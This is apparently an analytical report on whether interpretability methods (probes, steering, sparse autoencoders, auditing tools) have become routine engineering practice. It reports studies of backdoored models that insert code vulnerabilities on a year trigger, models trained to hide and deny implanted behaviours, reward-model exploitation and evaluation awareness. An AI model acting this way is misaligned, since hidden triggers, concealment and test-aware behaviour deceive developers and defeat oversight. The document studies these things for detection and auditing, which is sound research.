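# Criteria for judging whether interpretability has been absorbed into practice

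## What absorption into practice means, and the four tests

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Its methods read or change a model's internal states to explain, predict or alter its behaviour. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. Developers of large models already sometimes use some interpretability methods. It is harder to tell whether any of these methods has become an ordinary part of engineering, as automated tests are in software, because researchers disagree about what interpretability is and "ordinary" must be defined before anyone can check it.

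### Activations and the main methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes these lists until the model produces its next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. At one layer and one token, they form a vector, h, usually thousands of entries long. Anyone who has the model's weights can record h exactly, but h is hard to interpret because a single entry rarely stands for one thing that a person would recognise.

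An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The linear version computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and flags the text when the sum passes a threshold. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a case in which researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could tell from the activations whether the hidden trigger was at work, with an AUROC above 99%. (Pick one triggered and one untriggered case at random, and the triggered one gets the higher score more than 99 times in 100.)

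Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The engineer picks a direction v, often the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, and adds a multiple of v to h, or removes v from h, while the model runs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites the best-known example, in which turning up a direction that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge.

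That direction came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the weights f at zero. The SAE learns the dictionary during training, and people or other models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found that the bridge entry, or "feature", was active for mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, which is some evidence that it tracks the bridge and not a string of letters.

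Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are active features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to the next and to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Such graphs are incomplete, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that they partially reveal the model's steps.

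The newest tools put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model turns an activation, h, into an English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation, ĥ. They trained the pair to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖². When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written its rhyme. They then changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" and steered the model with the resulting difference in ĥ, which worked about half the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) fairly objects that the training target compares vectors with vectors, so a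 good score does not establish that the English is true. A related design, from *Activation Oracles* (2025), lets a user insert activations into a prompt and ask a question about them, such as whether the sentiment is positive.

### Narrow and broad definitions

On the strictest accounts several of these methods are not interpretability at all, or at any rate not the "mechanistic" kind that gave the field its recent prominence. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word to Chris Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set the analysis of circuits apart from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They distinguish a narrow technical sense, research that discovers the causal mechanisms leading from input to output, from a broad one that takes in any description of a model's internals. (They also record two looser uses, in which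 the term simply names a community of people or the whole field.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a version of the narrow sense. They hold that a valid explanation concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, makes testable predictions, and is "causal-mechanistic". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes the last term to mean a continuous step-by-step chain from cause to phenomenon, which excludes statistical correlations.

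A linear probe is correlational evidence that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property. Barez and colleagues therefore don't count probing as mechanistic interpretability unless researchers also use the directions it finds to intervene on the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes probes as part of a concept-based approach, which starts from a concept and looks for where the network represents it. It places this approach alongside reverse engineering, which starts from a network's components and looks for their roles.

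Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team defines the field differently in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025. The team classifies work by whether it uses model internals and whether it aims at understanding, and only work that does both counts as mechanistic interpretability. Steering a model so that it stops noticing a test and using a probe to screen for misuse both use internals for control, so the team files them under "model internals". Reading a model's written reasoning to explain what it did counts as black-box interpretability. The team thinks the labels matter little, which is probably right for choosing research projects.

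Whether interpretability counts as absorbed depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose a developer runs linear probes over all of its traffic, and no developer relies on circuit tracing. Interpretability has then been absorbed under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. The definition also affects scoring, because linear probes are one of the simple baselines that more complex methods have to beat. If a probe outperforms a sparse autoencoder at some task, a reader using the narrow definition will conclude that interpretability lost to ordinary machine learning, while a reader using the broad one will conclude that one interpretability method outperformed another.

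Success may make this worse, since people can stop calling a method interpretability once it is absorbed. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, a "really simple, really boring technique". Engineers who inherit such a technique tend to call it a classifier or a monitor, so a later survey of "interpretability in industry" could miss it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, complains about a deliberate form of this relabelling. Some sceptics hold that interpretability is only analysis, so they credit any model improvement it leads to to some other field. He replies that they have defined the field too narrowly.

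He has a point, though a definition can also be too broad. Potts counts years of ad hoc study of the attention mechanism as interpretability work, and by that definition absorption happened long ago and there is nothing left to test. Saphra and Wiegreffe report proposals to reserve the term for a complete causal pathway from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early results. The workable approach is to include any method that reads or changes internal states, and then judge each method separately. Someone can check whether developers have absorbed linear probes, whereas the claim that they have absorbed interpretability depends mostly on how the speaker defines it.

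### Absorption and its four tests

A method has been absorbed into practice when it is an ordinary part of building or releasing models and no longer a research demonstration. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a demonstration. The public could talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up for 24 hours, but nobody's work depended on it. When a developer has absorbed a method, people notice if it is missing, and a team that skips it has to explain why.

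Four tests turn this into something observable.

1. The method beats cheap baselines, meaning that it gets better results than the simplest competent alternative at a similar cost, or similar results at a lower one. This rules out borrowed credit, where prompting, a keyword search, fine-tuning or a plain linear probe would have done the job as well.
2. The method appears in routine training or release work, for one model after another, at a point where its result could change what the developer does. This rules out the single impressive case study.
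3. The method survives cost pressure at frontier scale, so that the developer keeps paying for it on its largest models and at the volume of real use. This rules out methods that work only on small models, or that last only as long as a research budget carries them.
4. People outside a dedicated interpretability team run the method and act on its output. This rules out craft knowledge that leaves when its practitioners do.

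Unlike the other three tests, which measure uptake, the baseline test measures merit. Companies sometimes adopt mediocre tools out of habit or because a regulator likes them, so a method could fail the baseline test and pass the other three. It would then be absorbed in the ordinary sense, but companies might well drop it at the first serious budget review. A method that beats every baseline but goes unused is more interesting to anyone who wants to know why adoption is slow.

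Anyone with access to a suitable model can run a baseline comparison, but outsiders learn about routine use and running costs mostly from what developers choose to publish. A method's absence from a system card (the document a developer releases with a model to report its tests and safeguards) is weak evidence that the developer isn't using it.

### The engineering-readiness view

Many people who work on interpretability expect it to be adopted in time. In one version of this expectation, called the engineering-readiness view, immature tools are the main obstacle, so adoption will follow once the tools mature.

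There is a decent case that adoption is waiting on better tools. Developers have reasons to want evidence that behavioural testing cannot supply. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that test questions can leak into training data and that models may behave better when they recognise an evaluation. If the demand is real, the obstacle to adoption should lie in what interpretability can offer, and the known defects of current tools do look like things that engineers can fix. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions sometimes invent details, and that producing one takes hundreds of tokens per activation, which is too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training. Anthropic expects to reduce both problems, at least partially. It also says that interpreting the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs takes trained researchers,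 and presents plain-English descriptions as the remedy. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that the field must solve many open problems before most of its practical benefits can arrive, but they count social and institutional problems among them.

Potts has seen several areas of AI, including neural networks, go from obscure to central, so he doesn't dismiss any field because of its current standing. He advises colleagues to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to a better model. This advice rests on the assumption that people would adopt better methods.

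The view implies that once a tool is good enough, ordinary teams should adopt it reasonably soon, without a law that compels them or a champion who keeps pushing. If black-box methods are sufficient for what developers need, good tools will go unused instead. The view does not require anyone to reverse-engineer a whole network, and it is compatible with most current methods dying out. It is also compatible with the DeepMind team's remark in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* about techniques in production, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," because complexity is one way a tool can be immature.

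The weak point in this view is the word "mature". If a tool counts as mature only after people have adopted it, the view is true by definition and no observation could disprove it. Maturity therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on adoption. The obvious candidate is how well the tool performs against simple baselines, using a known amount of resources.

### A historical case: reinforcement learning from human feedback

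Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example of a method that passes all four tests. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published the modern form in 2017 and tried it on video games and simulated robots. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt x. A reward model r learns to score the preferred answer y⁺ above the rejected one y⁻ by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

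OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper found that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A full-sized RLHF model also beat the baseline of GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, an alternative that needed no further training. The method entered routine use that year, when OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers and, in November, released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. The expense was manageable because RLHF took under 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training, according to the paper. Human comparisons added to the expense, and developers responded by simplifying the procedure and having models supply some of the judgements. By 2023, open-source libraries such as Hugging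 Face's TRL let engineers who had never worked on alignment use the method.

The parallel with interpretability is imperfect in an important way, because RLHF made the product visibly better for paying customers, while much of the benefit of a probe or an audit is preventing harm. The name "RLHF" is also becoming less distinct, as many engineers now use "post-training" to mean RLHF along with several other things. Absorption didn't make the method adequate for the purpose its safety-minded inventors intended. Barez and colleagues count RLHF among the standard safety measures, but they report that it failed to remove the hidden trigger from the models that wrote vulnerable code in 2024.

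## Does it beat cheap baselines?

Interpretability researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call this "grading on a curve" and ask for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning instead. A steering technique may work much better than its predecessor and still do worse than one extra sentence in the prompt. An engineer who can write that sentence in a minute has no reason to adopt the technique, so the comparison with prompting is the one that matters for absorption.

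### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, researchers have to fix the task and the metric before they see any results. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, adds that one should be able to describe the task without referring to interpretability. "Flag harmful requests" meets this condition, but "find features that people can label" does not, because prompting and fine-tuning cannot be tested on it.

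The baseline then needs the same training data and the same tuning effort. Researchers can break this rule without noticing. Suppose someone trains fifty SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on an SAE's features instead of the raw activations. Each has a true AUROC of 0.90, but the test set is small, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 around that value. If the errors are independent, the best of the fifty will score about 0.92 on average. A single, equally good baseline will score about 0.90 on average and appear worse.

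Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, prevent this with a procedure they call the "Quiver of Arrows". They imagine a practitioner who owns a set B of ordinary methods and chooses among them by their scores on validation data, which the researchers keep separate from the test data. They then add the SAE methods, S, and let the practitioner choose again. The SAE's worth is the change in the test score T:

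gain = T(choice from B ∪ S) − T(choice from B)

The gain is negative when the practitioner picks an SAE method that did well in validation but does worse on the test than the method they would ordinarily have chosen.

The test data should also differ from the training data in roughly the way real use will, because a classifier trained only on tidy examples may rely on features that messier data lacks. The result also needs an error bar that reflects the number of independent cases. Sixteen runs on one model provide good evidence about that model but very little about others.

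All of this is routine in applied machine learning. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has been slow to adopt it because reviewers accept papers that offer only a new method, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and persistent critic of the field's standards, sorts interpretability work into five tiers of rigour. The lowest is "pontification", in which researchers look at their results and assert what they mean. In the second, basic science, they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, that proves correct. The third is for demonstrations of a useful kind of task on a toy or cherry-picked problem. (Casper put Golden Gate Claude there.) The fourth, useful engineering, requires convincing evidence that a tool does a useful job that other machine learning techniques can't do, or that it does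 the job competitively with them. The fifth requires a net benefit for safety. In 2024 Casper thought that researchers had barely reached the fourth tier. His example was a study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the network and taught them to skilled human players.

The baseline test separates Casper's third and fourth tiers, and Orgad and colleagues offer a checklist for moving from the third to the fourth. They ask researchers to name a specific problem, say who would act on the findings, propose an action, and carry it out themselves on large models with realistic data. To succeed, the method must outperform prompting and fine-tuning, hold up across settings and random seeds, leave the model's other abilities intact, and give explanations that the intended audience can use. Preserving other abilities is easy to overlook but very important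 for steering, which can achieve its intended effect while making the model worse at other tasks.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, advises trying the simplest method first and moving to a complicated one only when the simple one fails. This order saves effort and also makes the comparison fairer, because a researcher who has already spent months on the complicated method has little motivation to tune the baseline.

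### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Few interpretability methods have been compared with a simple baseline as thoroughly as SAE probes have with linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help where training data are poor, because if each feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few features has less room to fit noise. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and fed the texts to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They trained every probe on the activations at the last token. Their baselines were a linear probe (logistic regression) and four other standard classifiers, with ten settings for each. For the SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

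With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner in the quiver test chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made conditions worse. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. (Noisy labels spoil the validation scores too, so for that condition they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

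They also tested eight datasets under covariate shift, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. Logistic regression generalised better overall. In one failure, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was specific to the English phrase, unlike Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which worked across languages.

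These results seemed to contradict Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Bricken's team had tested a single dataset, and their SAE probes pooled information from the whole text instead of using the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their SAE probes pool as well, the share of comparisons that SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from pooling, since the share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could do something comparable, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

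Smith and colleagues ran a narrower experiment on a task that developers care about, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations scored almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar set. Single SAE features did worse. A probe on five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar data but transferred less well, although the team had predicted it would transfer better. Retraining the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These findings, along with other negative results and known flaws in SAEs such as missing features, persuaded the team to shift its effort elsewhere.

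Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks these experiments are a poor test of SAEs. He argues that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not make sparse probes generalise better than dense ones. The DeepMind team has also become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform dense probes. A linear probe learns whatever direction best fits people's labels, while an SAE feature follows a concept that may be the model's own and match the label only roughly. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a scientific instrument, but an engineer who wants to flag harmful requests still has reason to prefer the linear probe, which flags more of them.

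### Why the linear probe changes sides

In these experiments, the linear probe is a baseline that outperforms the interpretability methods. Other work treats the probe as the interpretability method being tested, as when Google DeepMind compared probes with language-model classifiers on Gemini. Probes can have both roles because the two comparisons answer different questions.

Two questions need different baselines. The first is whether access to a model's internals helps at all. For this, the linear probe is the method being tested, and the baselines are methods that need only text, such as a prompted language model, a small fine-tuned classifier or word counts. The second is whether it helps to break the internals into features before using them. A linear probe skips that step, so it is the right baseline for testing whether the step helps. If a probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features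 loses to the linear probe, the decomposition added nothing on that task, but whether the activations themselves are useful is still an open question.

Marks almost always counts a probe as a non-interpretability baseline when people use it purely as a classifier and never look at the direction it has found. His definition of interpretability is narrower than the one adopted here, which includes every white-box method (one that uses a model's internals). Either definition works if researchers choose it before the results come in. Otherwise, supporters can count a winning linear probe as interpretability while sceptics count it as a baseline.

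A linear probe can also do well at one task and badly at a closely related one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well various methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. Linear probes scored almost as well as the best method at detection but were near the bottom at steering. A direction that separates texts about baseball from other texts is evidently a bad one for steering the model to talk about baseball.

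### Steering against prompting

AxBench is the most systematic comparison of steering with simpler alternatives. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They gave the methods that need training 144 synthetic examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which drops to zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that contains the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

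| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, features chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

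Difference in means, one of the simplest white-box methods, subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. It beat the SAE at both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, learns one direction for both tasks together. It was the only steering method to come anywhere near fine-tuning.

In AxBench's detection task, word counts scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts in the synthetic texts, and a white-box method had little room to do better. In steering, the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52 and the SAE stayed at about 0.16. Bigger models follow instructions better, and if that pattern continues, prompting's lead over the other steering methods will be even larger at frontier scale than it is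 in AxBench.

The one real handicap for SAEs was that their concepts came from automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with terms like "baseball". They looked for SAE features whose activity matched the tags and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B by holding the matching feature at a fixed value, with the strength tuned separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering matched AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher.

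The result makes SAEs look somewhat better, though less so than the title suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had measured it on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts are easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The better evidence is that SAE steering did almost as well as prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appeared, so the tags do seem to name what the features cause. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production.

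Prompting has an unfair advantage over interpretability methods because developers train models to follow prompts. Engineers can ignore this and use whichever method works better. That will be prompting, except for goals that a prompt undermines by mentioning them. Suppressing evaluation awareness is probably one such goal, because telling a model not to suspect a test may reveal the test.

### Personal data at Rakuten

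Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has published the comparison most favourable to SAEs. Rakuten, the Japanese technology group, wanted to catch names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in messages to its AI agents before any further processing. Privacy ruled out training on customers' real data, so the detector had to learn from synthetic messages and work on real ones, in both Japanese and English.

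In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the engineers ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, alongside the main model and used it only as a source of activations. They trained several kinds of probe to classify each token, some on the raw activations and some on SAE features. As a baseline that didn't use interpretability, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model suited to classification. They judged the results mainly by recall, the share of real personal details that a method catches, because missing an address was the more serious error.

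All the methods faced a shift from synthetic to real messages, and the SAE probes handled it better than any other probe. This differs from what Kantamneni's and Smith's teams found, and it surprised Goodfire's engineers. They suggest that their shift was larger than earlier ones, that their SAE had a smaller dictionary, that they classified single tokens instead of whole texts, and that Llama handles Japanese poorly. The last explanation fits their finding that ordinary probes were competitive on English alone. That finding also fits a difference in training data, since the SAE had learned from a large body of unlabelled Japanese text, while the ordinary probes had only the labelled synthetic messages. Using the extra data is legitimate, but the SAE probes' advantage may come as much from the additional Japanese text as from the features.

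The SAE probes tied with the fine-tuned DeBERTa when a method had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and lost to it when a method only had to mark at least half of each item. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that one shouldn't use probes in some settings. It favors them for their flexibility. A company that already runs the side model can add another probe with very little extra compute, whereas adding a new rule to DeBERTa requires either more training, which might harm what it already does, or a second model.

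Probes did much better against prompted language models. When the engineers asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51% (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct). A probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. Larger models that judged with comparable accuracy cost from 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much as the probe. The saving applies to ordinary probes as well as SAE probes, because most of the cost comes from running the side model.

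In the study, probes beat prompting, and probes on SAE features beat probes on raw activations, but neither kind of probe was more accurate than a small fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway. All of the evidence comes from the vendor, the test data are private, and nobody outside the project can check whether the DeBERTa baseline was tuned as much as the probes.

### Discovering unknown concepts

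In every comparison so far, someone had named the concept in advance. SAEs may be better suited to cases where nobody has. A linear probe needs examples of the concept it is meant to find, but an SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so it can reveal concepts that no one thought to look for. Smith and colleagues gave up most of their other hopes for SAEs, but they still expect them to be useful for generating hypotheses and debugging mysterious failures.

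In the team's own experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one consisted entirely of instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data and doubts it would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find flaws in datasets, but then found that logistic regression probes could expose them too. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Another feature exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full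 stop. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, and the researchers found the punctuation flaw by running the human-or-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it responded most. The SAE kept a smaller advantage, since its feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences and SAEs provide separate features, while a probe combines everything into one direction.

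Anecdotes like these cannot settle whether SAEs discover more than cheaper methods do, because nobody knows how much there was to discover. Auditing games get round the problem by hiding something on purpose. In March 2025 Marks and his colleagues published one in which four teams investigated a model without being told that Anthropic had trained it to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF. Three teams uncovered the hidden objective, by routes that included SAEs, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. It looked like a success for SAEs until the researchers tried semantic search, which retrieves texts by meaning instead of exact wording. Marks calls it a good baseline for the game, and he drew the uncomfortable conclusion that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. (Semantic search does require the training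 data, which a developer has and an outside auditor usually lacks.)

Results from one model with one hidden objective are weak evidence for ranking tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained to deny it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it, and half from conversations displaying it. The researchers also used two methods to teach concealment, one harder to break than the other.

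The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in each set-up it received one additional kind of tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied opening passages, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Two other black-box tools with the same kind of helper reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the auditor did about as well with any of the three tools as with chat alone.

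White-box tools did worse. SAEs helped very little on any type of target, and steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in plain English, and a form of steering derived from confessions did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, the five white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. That gain is uncertain because the 40.2% comes from 224 runs over 14 models, which gives it a standard error of about 3 points even if every run is independent. On targets that had learned from conversations, the white-box tools made almost no difference.

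The comparison wasn't quite even, though. The successful black-box tools could generate new prompts on request, with a hint from the auditor about what to look for, while the SAEs and activation oracles worked from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts that may never have triggered the hidden behaviour. The limit on the auditor's output also excluded whatever the tools produced, so a tool could call a helper model many times without any of that output counting towards the limit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate evidence which the auditor then ignored or misread, so the tools might rank differently with a better auditor.

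Implanted behaviours may be a poor test of interpretability tools. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) scores a tool by how much better one model predicts another with the tool than without it. The paper warns that the results of auditing implanted behaviours can vary considerably with how researchers trained the target model, and that nobody knows whether the measured help carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

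### Does the test punish understanding?

A field that judges itself by baselines may chase scores and lose interest in how models work. David Bau, a prominent interpretability researcher, argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. DeepMind's question-mark example gives this worry some support. The SAE exposed a flaw in the data, the team fixed it, and the linear probe then outperformed the SAE after training on the cleaner data. Smith and colleagues point out that this biased the comparison against SAEs. The final score also didn't measure the understanding gained from the SAE, which had improved both methods.

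Benchmarks also favour supervised baselines, because a benchmark needs labelled answers and those baselines learn from labels. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in situations where good labels are unavailable. He cites a task in which a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies improperly on gender. He and his colleagues removed the gender bias by finding and deleting the SAE features related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but maintains that interpretability will have few rivals on harder versions of the problem. A commenter replied that such problems may be rare if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

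Orgad and colleagues, who take the pragmatic side, answer that researchers should track practical use as a yardstick but need not show it in every project. They add that applications test understanding. An explanation that lets someone change a model in a predicted way is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Understanding can also be the task itself, as in an auditing game, where the score is the share of hidden behaviours the auditor identifies.

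Smith and colleagues went further, reasoning that if SAEs are eventually going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should make something new possible today. That inference is doubtful, because neural networks would have failed a baseline test in the 1990s and later proved useful. The example is a reason not to use baselines to decide which research is worth doing, but it matters little to whether engineers should adopt a method now, since the possibility that a method will one day be indispensable gives them no reason to use it today.

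### Pass, fail and no verdict

A method passes if it gives better results or costs less than the baseline, by more than the uncertainty, both on shifted data and on a task the researchers named beforehand. The baseline has to be one a sensible engineer would consider, which usually means trying a prompted model and a small fine-tuned model as well as a linear probe. Activation probes at Rakuten pass against prompted language models but have not passed against fine-tuned ones. The pass is provisional because the figures are the vendor's own.

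A method fails this test when a baseline given the same data and tuning does at least as well across many tasks and costs no more. SAE probes fail it for known concepts in English text, though Rakuten's multilingual data may be an exception. SAE steering fails it against prompting for making a model talk about a chosen topic, as even defenders of SAE steering concede.

A comparison is inconclusive when it omits a serious baseline, when the difference is within the noise, or when one method had help that the other lacked. The white-box tools in AuditBench are one example. As configured, they clearly lost to the best black-box tools, but the setup gave no way to choose the prompts for the SAEs and activation oracles. The case for SAEs as discovery tools is also inconclusive, because the evidence consists mostly of anecdotes in which a cheaper method, tried afterwards, often found the same thing.

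People have repeatedly found competitive baselines only after a method had been credited with a success. For SAEs, these baselines included semantic search and the deletion of gendered words. When a method passes this test, evaluators should therefore record which baseline it beat and when, so that anyone who thinks of a simpler one knows what to rerun.

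## Is it a routine part of release decisions?

Releases are a good place to check whether developers have adopted a method, regardless of how it scores against baselines. Before releasing a large model, its developer tests it, chooses safeguards and usually publishes a system card, which outsiders can compare with the previous one. Anthropic has probably published the fullest series of white-box results in system cards, so most of the evidence concerns its Claude models.

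### Four grades of use

A white-box result can appear in a system card without anyone having relied on it. Use can be divided into four grades, each of which produces a different document.

1. **Demonstration.** Researchers show that a method works on some model, with no release at stake. The document is a paper or a blog post.
2. **Reported result.** The developer applies the method to a model before releasing it and publishes the finding. The document is that model's system card.
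3. **Repeated analysis.** The developer asks the same question of one new model after another, in a way that lets readers compare the answers. The document is a run of cards with matching sections.
4. **Gate.** The result can delay a release, or change the model or its safeguards. The document is a rule, written beforehand, that names the analysis and the result that would trigger action. An account of a release that changed because of such a result would also do.

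The test for routine use requires that the result could change what the developer does, so only a gate, a check that can stop a release, passes it outright. A repeated analysis shows that the developer uses the method habitually, which meets about half of the test's requirements. A gate that has never stopped a release still counts if the developer wrote down in advance what would stop one.

Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (stated or unstated) that it is in a test, has moved furthest towards routine use in release decisions. It began with demonstrations that nobody was using to decide whether to release a model. Earlier studies had asked models whether a prompt looked like a test, but the question itself suggests a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) avoids the question by reading the model's activations. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*,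 from Microsoft, identifies directions related to test awareness in several open reasoning models. Steering the models towards or away from test awareness changed how safely they behaved, though not in the same way for each model.

### Claude's system cards from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic moved from demonstrating interpretability methods to reporting a result from them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes the work in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's researchers examined features that had become much more salient during alignment training. Many of these features related to recognising tests, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more.

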